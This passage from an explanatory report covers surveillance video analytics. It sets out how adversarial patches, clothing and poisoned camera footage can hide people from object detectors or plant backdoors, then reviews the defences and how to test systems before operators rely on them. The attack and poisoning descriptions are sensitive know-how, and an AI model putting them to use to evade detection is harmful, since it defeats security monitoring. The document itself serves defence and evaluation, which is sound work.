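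Other evidence favors large general models more strongly than these modest gains do. Hasan and colleagues' pedestrian detector missed fewer people on CityPersons after training on varied outside data than after training on CityPersons itself. In Bengaluru, DAMO-YOLO-L detected cars just as well before fine-tuning as after. Continuous retraining also depends on a large general model as the teacher. An operator who could afford to run the teacher on every frame would have less need to retrain a student. Much of the benefit of retraining is therefore lower running costs.

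Local footage can still make a small model competitive with a larger one. After fine-tuning on the Bengaluru images, YOLO11S had a mean score of 0.429, slightly above the 0.403 that RT-DETR-X achieved with COCO training alone. YOLO11S has about an eighth as many parameters and needs about a twelfth of the computing per image. But the comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the images, and COCO is much smaller than the datasets used to train the newest general models. The fine-tuned detectors had also been trained on COCO first, so the local footage supplemented general training rather than replacing it.

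Synthetic video can show events that are too rare or dangerous to film. In the trade article *Real-world data remains the test for AI video analytics*, executives from two surveillance companies, Genetec and Eluviant, say synthetic video is useful for recognising objects but behaviour analysis depends more on real video. Genetec's Laurent Villeneuve also considers real footage essential for testing. The article gives no measurements to support these vendors' views.

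A fair comparison would give two teams the same budget, one to collect and label site footage and the other to generate synthetic video or adapt a larger general model, then test both systems on the same unfamiliar cameras. No such comparison appears to be public for surveillance systems. Which approach works better probably depends on how often the target appears. A traffic camera films thousands of cars in a day, so real examples are easy to collect. A school camera may never film a gun, so developers need staged or synthetic examples of guns, but the school's ordinary recordings can supply the phones, umbrellas and crisp packets that the model should learn to ignore.

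## Does real footage also protect against deliberate attacks?

Real footage probably doesn't protect against deliberate attacks by itself. A detector learns from deployment footage what cameras usually film, but an attacker looks for any input the detector gets wrong, however rare in ordinary life. The footage is more useful when developers add generated attacks to it or use it to check a defence.

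### Average error and worst-case error

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average error over the training images:

minimise over θ: E_{x,y}[L(f_θ(x), y)]

Here x is an image, y is the set of correct labels for it, f_θ(x) is the model's output and L is the size of the error. Footage of rainy nights adds images of those conditions to the average, so training reduces the errors on them.

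Adversarial training has a different goal. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: E_{x,y}[max_{δ∈S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The set S contains every allowed change δ, such as all the patterns that fit in a square on someone's chest. For each image, the inner step searches S for the most damaging change. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. Developers have to repeat the search throughout training, because a pattern that works against the current weights may fail after the next update.

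Extra footage improves the estimate of the average over x, but it doesn't hinder the search over δ. Suppose a detector fails on one in a billion possible shirt patterns. Those failures add almost nothing to its average error, and years of recordings would probably contain no example of them, but an attacker who can compute gradients may still find one in an afternoon.

### The case that more data helps

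The best theoretical argument for collecting more data also comes from Schmidt and colleagues. They studied two classes of points in d dimensions, each scattered randomly around its own centre. They chose the amount of scatter so that a simple classifier needs only one training example to get about 99% of new points right. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples n needed for the same accuracy under attack is roughly:

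c₁ · ε²√d ÷ log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no training method does much better than guessing on attacked points.

Each weight in this classifier is an average over the training examples, so it includes some of their random variation. The resulting errors mostly cancel out on ordinary points, but an attacker can make them all add up, as in the earlier sum over pixel values. More examples average out the variation, so in this simple setting enough ordinary data alone makes the classifier robust.

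Neural networks haven't behaved this way in practice. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They labelled the new images with an ordinary classifier, then trained new classifiers on the enlarged set in two ways. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

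| Training | Extra images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The extra images improved adversarial training by about 7 points but gave the ordinarily trained classifier no protection. Since the first and third classifiers learned from the same images, the difference between them must come from the training method.

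The result is still encouraging for operators who plan to use adversarial training, because they have plenty of unlabelled video. In a second test, on photographs of house numbers, 531,000 extra images raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0% without human labels and to 86.4% with them. But the extra images have to be relevant. For CIFAR-10, the team selected images that resembled the ten classes, and the first 100,000 provided about half of the gain.

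Later work suggests that the gains from scale shrink. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to reach 74% on CIFAR-10 under attack (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with the methods of the time. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, partly because some no longer looked like their original class. Matching that score by scaling alone would take an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre graphics processors, so better training methods matter more than adding data.

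Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They fitted this relation, where N is the number of training images:

attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀ N

By this formula, going from 10 million images to 10 billion lowers the success rate from 33.4% to 23.9%. Some of that gain probably comes from model size, because the models trained on more images also tended to be larger. The attacks in this study were fairly weak. They overlaid shapes, added noise or changed the style of a picture without using the model's gradients. The results are therefore little evidence of protection against an attacker who optimises a pattern against one detector.

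Nearly all of this evidence concerns classifiers that give one label to a whole image, often a very small one. A 416-by-416 detector input has 169 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. If the formula from Schmidt and colleagues applied to real pictures, the detector would need about 13 times as many examples for the same ε. It may not apply, since they found that the need for extra examples can nearly disappear for a different kind of data. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise reports that the number of extra examples depends on how the data are distributed.

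### No direct test on surveillance cameras

No public study appears to have trained one copy of a detector with deployment footage and another without it, then attacked both. Ullah and colleagues tested detectors on surveillance video with added noise and blur, but did not test deliberate attacks. Researchers who test defences mostly use street photographs or the COCO dataset. Cost is probably one reason, as *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes testing attacks and defences in the real world as "exceptionally costly".

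Indirect evidence suggests that changing the training images is not enough. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes patches made using COCO that also worked on detectors trained on another dataset, VOC. The patches reduced the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 28.00%, and that of a YOLO detector from 65.70% to 24.34%. Neither dataset is surveillance footage, so a detector trained on a site's own video could do better. But there is little reason to expect a large difference, especially as Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to a new source of photographs.

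### Training a detector on attacks

Adversarial training is harder for detectors than for classifiers because one image may contain dozens of people, each of whom could be wearing a patch. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that handles all the patches together. During training, it places patches at random positions on about half of the labelled objects, because a fixed position could teach the detector to locate objects by their patches. It then divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes do the most damage. It also adds faint noise to the whole image.

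The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision for detecting people, in per cent. The attacker knew each defence and optimised against it. The first texture is from Hu and colleagues in 2022, and the second is a later design that resembles camouflage.

| Defence | No attack | Patch | First texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, which masks suspicious regions | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
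| Adversarial training with faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered the detector's score on unattacked street photographs by less than one point and raised it by 40 points under the patch attack. Training on square patches alone did not work; the detector scored 35.4 under the same attack. Most of the improvement came from the faint noise over the whole image, perhaps because it kept the detector from learning to resist only small square patterns.

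Li and colleagues trained their detectors on COCO, without any surveillance footage. The protection therefore came from the attacks they generated, although site footage might improve it.

Training took 44 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, and the finished detector needs no extra computing in use. Protection varied between detectors, and average precision under one of the two textures was only 26.0 for FCOS and 16.8 for DN-DETR. The team left out the YOLO family, which many surveillance studies use, because the method must start from an adversarially trained network and none was available for YOLO. In a physical test on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, the detector found the wearers in most frames, but the team did not report an exact rate.

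A hardened detector can also help someone attack other systems. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared many image classifiers and found that attacks computed against adversarially trained models transferred better to other models. This is probably because adversarially trained models rely more on meaningful features that different networks share. A vendor that hardens its detector therefore has a stronger reason to stop people from copying it.

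### Finding and masking the patch

An approach that requires less work is to try to remove the patch before the image reaches the detector. A separate program searches for regions with unusually sharp changes between pixels, or uses a network trained to recognise patches, and then blanks or smooths the regions it finds. An operator could add this program without retraining the detector.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine defences against adversarial patches on 11 detectors, using 94 kinds of patch. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.7%. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%. PAD took around 30 seconds to process each image, while a camera running at 10 frames per second would record another 300 frames. NutNet was among the fastest.

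NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet was best at preventing attacks. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, while a program that blanks out too much can also hide the person. In the physical test, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and hid them.

That test used 540 frames from a phone, with printed patches 3 to 9 metres away. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a similar test of another defence on 600 frames. Both tests can reveal major failures, but neither covers the high camera positions, video compression and long distances of a working surveillance system.

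Cameras that analyse their own video need defences that use less computing power. *PatchBlock* (2026) presents a defence for small devices. In one comparison, it kept 68.65% accuracy under attack, while the older defence Jujutsu kept 60%. It also used less time and energy than the other defences tested.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Most of the masking results above came from attackers who targeted the detector and ignored the program in front of it. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the calculation. If D is the defence's processing step, the attacker lowers the score that remains after D:

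minimise over P: E_{x,t}[L_obj(D(x with t(P) pasted in))]

This is the earlier patch objective with one extra step and without the printing penalties. The attacker can also add a penalty for whatever the defence detects. Zheng and colleagues found that defences that depend on one visible cue, such as sharp pixel changes, were easier to bypass this way.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, show that weaker tests can make a defence look more effective than it is. They studied a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. With patches of the usual size, it kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37.3% for the unprotected detector. When the patches had sides 1.5 times as long, average precision was above 60% against an attacker who ignored the defence, but the defence gave no benefit against an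 attacker who knew about it. In physical tests, one set of clothing defeated nine defended detectors, with a success rate of about 65% or more against each.

The comparison by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. None of the ten defences that did not use adversarial training kept average precision above 6% against either clothing texture. Adversarial training does better because it includes a search for the worst input, though a detector may still fail on attacks outside the set S used in training.

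Keeping a defence secret might delay an attacker, but the same product may run at thousands of sites, and Swearingen has reportedly extracted models from camera hardware. It therefore makes sense to test a defence against an attacker who has a copy of it.

Even a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety. PAD held up relatively well in tests by Zheng and colleagues, who attribute this to its complex model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. That hinders gradient-based search, but an effective patch may still exist. A more patient attacker might find one by approximating the difficult step or searching without gradients.

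### Guarantees for small patches

Certified defences replace testing with a proof. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs a detector on many copies of an image, each with a different area masked. If one copy hides the whole patch but leaves enough of the person visible, the detector can still find the person. The proof covers every attacker who stays within set limits, such as one square patch covering 1% of the image, even if the attacker knows the defence. *ObjectSeeker*'s certified robustness was about 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of DetectorGuard, an earlier defence.

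In a surveillance frame shrunk to 640 by 360 pixels, a square covering 1% of the picture measures 48 by 48 pixels. It could completely hide a person 36 pixels tall, so no defence could guarantee detecting that person. Certification is more realistic at a doorway or ticket gate, where people fill much of the frame.

A guarantee also doesn't mean a defense works better against the attacks people actually use. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with one patch per person, its average precision was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which has a guarantee, and 87.4% with NutNet, which doesn't.

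Training can make certification much more effective. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied a masking defence called PatchCleanser to a road sign classifier. Before the classifier was trained to recognise partly covered signs, the defence could certify only 4.8% of the test images. After training on masked signs, it certified 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 2.4 points. Each image needed 666 passes through the network, which would mean 6,660 passes a second for one camera at 10 frames per second. An operator might therefore reserve the method for a few frames.

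### Checking across time and sensors

A surveillance system can also compare frames. If a person's track ends in the middle of an empty courtyard, the software could alert a guard. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend this kind of check, but they do not report how many attacks it catches.

Trackers also lose objects when nobody is attacking, so ordinary errors would often trigger the check. Retraining on real footage reduced these breaks in tracking in the street video studied by Paul and colleagues. Deployment footage may plausibly help indirectly, since a deliberate break would be easier to notice among fewer accidental ones. The check cannot help if the detector never finds the attacker, and the earlier attacks on trackers show that a false path can look continuous.

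Disagreement between a visible-light camera and a thermal camera could also warn of an attack. Suppose the visible-light detector misses ordinary people in 10% of frames, the thermal detector misses them in 5%, and the misses are independent. The detectors then disagree in 14% of frames (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05). If a printed shirt raises the visible-light miss rate to 80%, they disagree in 77% of frames, which should be easy to spot over a few seconds.

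If a garment hid its wearer from each sensor in 80% of frames, and the misses were independent, the sensors would disagree in only 32% of frames. They would disagree less often if the misses tended to coincide. Long and colleagues have already made clothing that hides its wearer from both sensors, so checking for disagreement is weaker against an attacker who prepared for it.

The table compares the defences, but the gains come from different tests and can't be used to rank them.

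| Defence | Measured gain | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, PBCAT | Average precision under a patch attack rose from 37.3% to 77.6% | 44 hours on eight graphics cards | Uneven across detectors, not tested on YOLO |
| Patch masking, NutNet | Average precision rose from 30.7% to 76.5% | Extra processing for every frame | Attackers can optimise against it |
| Certified masking of traffic signs | Share of images certified rose from 4.8% to 60.0% | Retraining, and 666 passes per image | Covers only small patches |
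| Consistency over time | None given by Dela Cruz and colleagues | Staff time to check broken paths | Ordinary tracking errors |
| Agreement between sensors | None given by Dela Cruz and colleagues | A second camera | Clothing that targets both sensors |

### Where deployment footage helps

Site recordings can supply the images x in the min-max objective. A developer would take ordinary frames from the cameras, generate patches on the people in them, and train the detector on the patched frames. The patches would appear at the right size and angle, with the site's lighting and background. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) criticises research that treats patches and natural noise as separate problems, and real footage would let developers train on both together.

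Labelling need not be a major obstacle. Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to supply the labels before adversarial training, and a detector could label site video in the same way. Nobody appears to have measured how much this helps on surveillance cameras, so a developer should compare the resulting model with one adversarially trained on general photographs.

Footage is also very good for measuring how often a defence raises false alarms. Because ordinary recordings contain almost no attacks, staff can provisionally count every warning about a patch as false. Suppose a masking program wrongly flags one passenger in 1,000 because of patterned coats, posters or shopping bags. A station with 100,000 passengers a day would get 100 false warnings a day, and staff could easily overlook one real attacker among them. If the program checked about 3,000 varied passengers without a false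 warning, staff could be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

Recorded attack attempts are rarer and more valuable. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch defences on a varied collection of attacks, which improved average precision by about 15 points. Against a kind of patch missing from the training data, average precision rose from 4.2% to 71.3% for one defence, SAC, but only from 18.3% to 22.4% for another, Ad-YOLO. Training on past attacks therefore does not reliably protect against new ones. Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained classifiers on images overlaid with geometric shapes. The classifiers handled new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours.

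An operator first has to find the attempted attacks. Staff could run a newer detector over stored video and look for people the live system missed. Most of these misses will be ordinary errors, which are worth labelling anyway. The operator also needs to restrict access to the video, because Thys and colleagues expected footage from a site to help an attacker design a better patch for that site.

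### When people on camera can change the model

When a system trains on footage from its own cameras, anyone who walks past can add to its training data. Data poisoning usually requires some access to the training set, but here an attacker may only need to stand in view of a camera.

In self-training, people the detector misses can become examples of background. So if someone wears an attack pattern that hides them in most frames, the retrained detector may miss people wearing it even more often.

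Some poisoning attacks lower a model's overall accuracy, and others cause errors on particular targets. A third kind, called a backdoor, leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a symbol on a bag. Laboratory studies have planted backdoors by changing a small share of the training images. The attacker in these studies usually controls both the images and their labels, whereas a passer-by controls only part of the scene and has to rely on the system to label it wrongly. Poisoning a model through a live camera is therefore harder, and laboratory success rates are a poor guide to how often it would work.

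The design of the system affects how far the damage spreads. If a large teacher model provides the labels, the attacker has to fool the teacher, but every small model trained on those labels can then learn its mistakes. If a group of cameras shares one retrained model, a poisoned scene at one camera can also affect the others.

Test-time adaptation creates a quicker version of the same problem. Suppose the system updates an internal average μ after each batch of frames:

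new μ = 0.9 × old μ + 0.1 × average of the recent frames

After 20 updates, about 88% of μ comes from those 20 batches, so someone who kept a strange pattern or a bright lamp in front of the camera could shift the values the model uses for everyone else. In experiments on image classifiers, a few malicious images in a batch could change the model's predictions for innocent images in the same batch. This damage can fade when normal video returns, whereas retraining can make an error last.

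The simplest safeguard is to freeze the model and change it only through tested releases. This stops an attacker from influencing what the model learns while it is running, but also stops it from adapting to changes such as winter conditions between releases. An operator who needs adaptation could run a frozen copy alongside the changing one and have staff inspect frames where their outputs differ.

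Human review works only if reviewers also see frames without boxes. A reviewer who spots a missed person and draws the box turns a poisoned image into a useful training example. The system should also limit how many frames it accepts from one path or one hour. At 10 frames per second, somebody who stands in view for an hour appears in 36,000 frames, which could outweigh the frames of everyone else at a quiet entrance.

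Before releasing a new version of the model, developers should test it on a fixed set of images that the live cameras cannot alter. This test can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but a backdoored model will pass unless the images include the trigger.

Provenance records help when staff discover a problem later. For every training image, the operator records the camera, the time, who or what supplied the label, and which model versions used the image. If staff learn that someone was manipulating camera 12 in May, they can trace the affected models and remove the images, which could otherwise bring the fault back at the next retraining. They can then roll back to a version from before May while the developers retrain.

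## How should a system be tested before anyone relies on it?

A buyer should test a system on video its developers have never had, then on the site's own cameras before anyone acts on the alerts, and finally with staged events and staged attacks. The tests should support a specific claim, such as "With these cameras and this software version, the system detects at least 90% of people who enter the rail yard at night, with no more than one false alert per camera per month." Unlike a vendor's claim of "95% accuracy", this one specifies the site, the event, the conditions and both kinds of error, so a test could prove it wrong.

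### Split the footage by camera and site

Developers divide labelled video into a training set and a test set. If they assign frames at random, near-identical frames end up in both. If a camera records 10 frames per second and 80% of the frames go into training, 96% of the test frames have at least one neighbour in the training set, recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later (1 − 0.2²). A model can get those frames right by memorising the neighbour, which inflates its score. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that most visual datasets have some leakage between training and test data, and that models memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies.

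Researchers who photograph wildlife with fixed cameras have the same problem, since one passing animal sets off a burst of pictures. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) keeps each burst entirely in training or entirely in testing. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) similarly groups some images into ten-minute blocks, and warns that a fixed camera also photographs the same background for months or years. Keeping bursts together doesn't solve the problem of repeated backgrounds, because one camera can still supply both training and test images.

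Splitting footage by date removes only part of the inflation in test scores. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits on a different task, separating the colours of a scene from its lighting. The model scored 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 when it trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 when it was tested on scenes it had never seen. The split by date therefore removed about a quarter of the inflation. *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation* (2021), a study of detecting photographs with false timestamps, also reports that every method did worse when no camera's images appeared in both the training and test sets.

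How to divide footage between training and testing depends on what the test is meant to show. A vendor who wants to sell a system to new customers should test it on sites whose footage was not used in training. An operator who has trained the model on its own cameras can test it on footage from later weeks, because those cameras will still have the same backgrounds when the system is in use. But that score is not evidence of how the model will perform on cameras the operator adds later.

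Near-duplicate frames also make results look more certain than they are. Rashidi calculated confidence intervals for the anomaly detectors by resampling individual frames, which treats neighbouring frames as independent evidence. Resampling whole clips or cameras would give wider, more accurate intervals.

### Keep the test footage hidden

Developers can tune a product to any footage they hold, sometimes without meaning to. When the British Home Office built i-LIDS, the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, it therefore withheld part of the footage from manufacturers. Howell (2005) explains in *CCTV image library established* that testing a system in enough places and weather conditions could take up to a year, by which time the technology was often out of date.

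*The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011) describes six scenarios, including abandoned bags, parked vehicles and people between two security fences. Each scenario had three equivalent sets of video: a public one for training, a public one for testing and a private one for the official evaluation. The sets for detecting events each ran to about 24 hours or more and mixed ordinary activity with acted events. The testers played the whole private set into the product, which had ten seconds to report each event, and afterwards erased any video it had stored. They combined recall and precision into one score:

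F1 = (α + 1) × recall × precision ÷ (recall + α × precision)

A larger α gives more weight to recall. The testers used a larger α for systems that only trigger recording, because false alarms matter less there than in a control room. Manufacturers needed an F1 of 0.7 on the public test set to apply, and the Home Office kept the final pass marks secret.

Passing the i-LIDS test was weaker evidence than it sounds that a system would work at a new site. Manufacturers could tune their product to each camera view in the scenario, and the private tracking videos were new footage from exactly the same views as the public ones. The acted events were also much more frequent than real intrusions at a working site, which made precision look higher than it would be there.

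i-LIDS has now closed. CAST's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, a withdrawn government page, gives 30 November 2014 as the date when the Home Office stopped distributing the videos. The testing company BRE went on offering evaluations, but BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme* now states that the programme has shut down. NPSA, the successor to CPNI, planned to consult on a replacement until April 2025, and none appears to be public.

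NIST went further in its ActEV evaluations by collecting teams' software rather than their results. In the 2020 round (*2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video*, 2021), NIST's computers ran each team's system on 140 hours of hidden video. Godil, Lee and colleagues, who describe the round, point out that organisers otherwise have to trust participants not to look at the test set. NIST also rescored any system that ran slower than real time as if it had stopped when the time ran out. The two threats among the 37 activities, abandoning a package and stealing an object, were among the hardest to detect. An average over all activities can therefore hide the results a security buyer needs most.

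The hidden rounds ended in 2021. In the challenge that followed, according to NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* (2024), teams downloaded the test video and ran their systems on their own computers. The rules forbade them to watch the video, but the test set stayed the same from 2022 to 2024, and each team could submit up to 50 results. With that many attempts, a team can end up choosing the version of its system that happens to suit the test video.

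NIST returned to hidden data in the summer of 2026 with a broader programme, AITE. Organisations can supply private test data, and NIST runs the submitted models on it. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). One of the tests concerns public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) describes 9,000 images from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. The model receives three images at a time and answers whether they show a public safety event. Its score, where lower is better, is:

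score = share of events missed + 1,980 × share of harmless sets flagged

The 1,980 comes from counting a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss and assuming that 1% of cases are real events (20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01). A model that always answers "no" scores 1. With only 3,000 sets of images, two false alarms are enough to score worse than that model. A school looking for guns would probably want to count a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which would reduce the 1,980 to about 5.

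The test also leaves out much of a surveillance system's work, because someone has already picked the moments to examine. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that AITE results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. IEC's 2026 standard sets out common test methods and grading rules for video analytics. These grades can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but they can't replace a test at the site.

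An operator can apply the main safeguard without a national laboratory. Staff record and label video from the site, run the vendor's product on a computer with no outside connection, and give the vendor only the totals. If they share the clips the product missed to help the vendor improve it, they need new clips for the next test.

### Run the system silently

In silent running, the system analyses live camera footage and records alerts, but they trigger no response. The site keeps its existing security arrangements. Staff review the alerts afterwards and count the false ones, so a false alert caused by a bag of crisps takes a few seconds to review and does not lead to a police call.

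Silent running can reveal problems that tests on stored clips may miss, such as a poor network link or an overloaded server. Staff should also unplug a camera and check that the system reports the fault. The 2021 edition of BS 8418, a British standard for remotely monitored cameras, sets requirements for recognising and indicating specific faults, according to NSI's *Technical Bulletin No. 0060 Publication of BS 8418 2021* (2021).

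A checklist from the supplier Dynamic CCTV, based on an older edition of the standard, calls for seven days of testing and any necessary repairs before live alarms go out. A week is enough to expose a badly drawn zone or a branch in front of a lens, but it is too short to cover different seasons and may not include a wet night.

Technicians usually adjust thresholds and zones during this period, which creates another kind of leakage. If they keep changing the settings until last week's false alerts disappear, last week's count is no longer a fair forecast of future false alerts. They should freeze the settings and then measure a new period. The operator also needs to decide beforehand what a reviewer who finds a real emergency in the log should do.

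### Estimate the missed events

Staff can't search all the unflagged video for missed events, but they can watch a random sample and scale up the result:

estimated misses = number of unflagged clips × (misses found ÷ clips watched)

estimated recall = confirmed events ÷ (confirmed events + estimated misses)

In a hypothetical test, 50 cameras run for 10 days and produce 720,000 one-minute clips. The system correctly flags 400 people entering a closed area. Staff watch 3,000 of the other clips, or 50 hours of video, and find three missed entries. That suggests about 720 misses in total and a recall of 36%. Because this estimate is scaled up from only three misses, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 16% to 73%.

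Staff can estimate recall much more precisely by sampling clips where misses are likely. Suppose a simple motion filter, separate from the system under test, finds movement in 36,000 of the clips, and all 720 missed entries are among them. A random 3,000 of those clips would contain about 60 misses. The estimate would still be 36%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 30% to 42% for the same 50 hours of work. Staff should also check some clips from outside this group, because the filter may have missed people too. A motion filter would be a poor choice for abandoned bags, which don't move.

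Human reviewers also overlook things. If two people watch the same clips separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough correction:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If reviewer A finds 50 misses, reviewer B finds 48, and 40 of these are the same, the estimated total is 60, two more than the 58 they found between them. This assumes that the reviewers overlook misses independently. Both may overlook a person in deep shadow, so the true total is probably higher.

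### Stage the rare events

Randomly sampled footage can't test whether a system detects a gun in a school, because the sample will almost certainly contain none. Someone has to stage the event. Nextgov's *NIST Is Staging An Armed Robbery To Improve Video Surveillance* (2019) reports that NIST sought a contractor in 2019 to film simulated armed robberies of a convenience store, with a concealed gun that was either an exact replica or real and unloaded. Most sites can stage something much simpler. Staff can warn anyone who might otherwise respond, then leave a suitcase on a platform or climb a fence.

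The staged events should vary in the ways real ones might. The i-LIDS videos were labelled with details such as the time of day, the distance and a description of the person, so a tester can see whether the system misses more events at night or far from the camera. The people who tune the system should not know when the events will be staged.

Suppose the system detects all 30 staged events. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of 30 detections in a row is (1 − m)³⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

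m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

A system that detects all 30 events in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If it missed one of the 30, that upper limit would rise to about 15%.

False alarms work in a similar way, except that the tester counts them over time. One camera running for one day is a camera-day. If false alarms occur at an average rate of r per camera-day, the chance of none in 10 camera-days is e^(−10r). Setting that to 5% gives:

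r = 3.0 ÷ 10 = 0.3 per camera-day

A system that raised no false alarms in the test could therefore still raise 300 a day at a site with 1,000 cameras. The table shows how much error-free testing stricter claims require.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 staged events |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 staged events |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 staged events |
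| Fewer than 0.1 false alarms per camera-day | 30 camera-days |
| Fewer than 0.01 false alarms per camera-day | 300 camera-days |

All of these figures assume that the results are independent and that the test conditions are typical of later use. Thirty walks past one camera by the same person, in the same coat on the same afternoon, break the first assumption. A standard correction for results that come in groups is:

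effective number = n ÷ [1 + (g − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of events, g is the number of events in each group, and ρ is how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If six people each stage five events and ρ is 0.5, the 30 events give only as much information as 10 independent ones, and a perfect score could still occur with a miss rate as high as 26%. The tester cannot measure ρ from a perfect score, so it is safer to use more people, days and cameras than to repeat the same walk.

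The same applies to camera-days. Ten days on one camera include ten nights but only one view. Testing ten cameras for one day adds more views but covers only one day's weather, and a rainstorm can set off false alarms on all of them at once. For a large site, 30 varied cameras over 10 separate days would be a reasonable start towards the 300 camera-days in the table.

### Test attacks separately

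A system should be tested against attacks separately, and that test should have its own score. The test report should state what the attacker knew about the system, because attacks get stronger as the attacker knows more.

| Attacker's knowledge | What the tester tries |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the software | A hood, an umbrella or a large box |
| Public detectors only | A pattern computed against several public models |
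| A purchased copy of the product | Patterns adjusted after repeated trials on that copy |
| The model and its defences | A pattern computed against the detector and defences together |

For each attack, people walk the same route in clothes with the attack pattern and, as controls, in plain clothes and in clothes with a random pattern. Suppose they make 60 walks in each outfit, and the system raises an alert on 57 walks in plain clothes, 55 with the random pattern and 30 with the attack pattern. The attack pattern then prevents alerts on 25 more walks than the random pattern does, or about 42% of the 60.

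Three distances, three camera models, daylight and infrared, and three kinds of clothing make 54 combinations. Ten walks for each would make 540, which would take nine hours at one a minute. Even if all 10 walks in a combination trigger alerts, the attack could still succeed 26% of the time, so testers should do more walks in the conditions that matter most at the site.

The tester should record how long each person was in view, the longest run of frames in which the system failed to detect them, whether the tracker kept the same identity for them, and whether an alert arrived. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend reporting how well an attack keeps working over time and across sensors, cameras and distances, and how realistic it would be to wear or carry. Garments that the wearer can switch on need testing both on and off. The results apply only to the attacks that were tested.

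### What to report and when to test again

The test report should let a stranger repeat the test and judge whether it still applies.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The event, the site and the acceptable rates of misses and false alerts |
| System | Software version, thresholds, zones, camera models, mounting heights and firmware |
| Footage | Cameras, dates, hours, light and weather, and any overlap with the training data |
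| Events | How many were real or staged, and the people and distances involved |
| Errors | Counts and confidence limits for each camera and condition |
| Attacks | Attacker's knowledge, clothing, distances, cameras and time in view |
| Limits | Places and conditions in which nobody should rely on the system |

Counts matter because "100% detected" could mean 3 out of 3 or 300 out of 300. Results for each camera matter because a good average can include one camera that detects nothing. The last row may be the most useful to the people in the control room. In *The importance of testing analytics algorithms in the real world*, the camera maker Axis treats it as normal for field testing to produce a list of situations in which a product is not recommended.

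Staff should retest the system after any software change, including an update the vendor describes as minor. They can replay the hidden recordings through the old and new versions overnight and compare the results event by event, since a version with a better average may still miss events the old one caught. They should also repeat the attack test, because a new detector may resist the old patterns but fail on different ones.

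Staff need to stage test events again after a change of camera, lens, height or firmware, because replaying old recordings tests the system only on images from before the change. They also need to do this when the lighting changes, an entrance is rebuilt or a seasonal market fills an empty square. A system tested from May to August has no results for snow or long winter nights, so the operator should limit any performance claim to the months tested until a winter test is complete.

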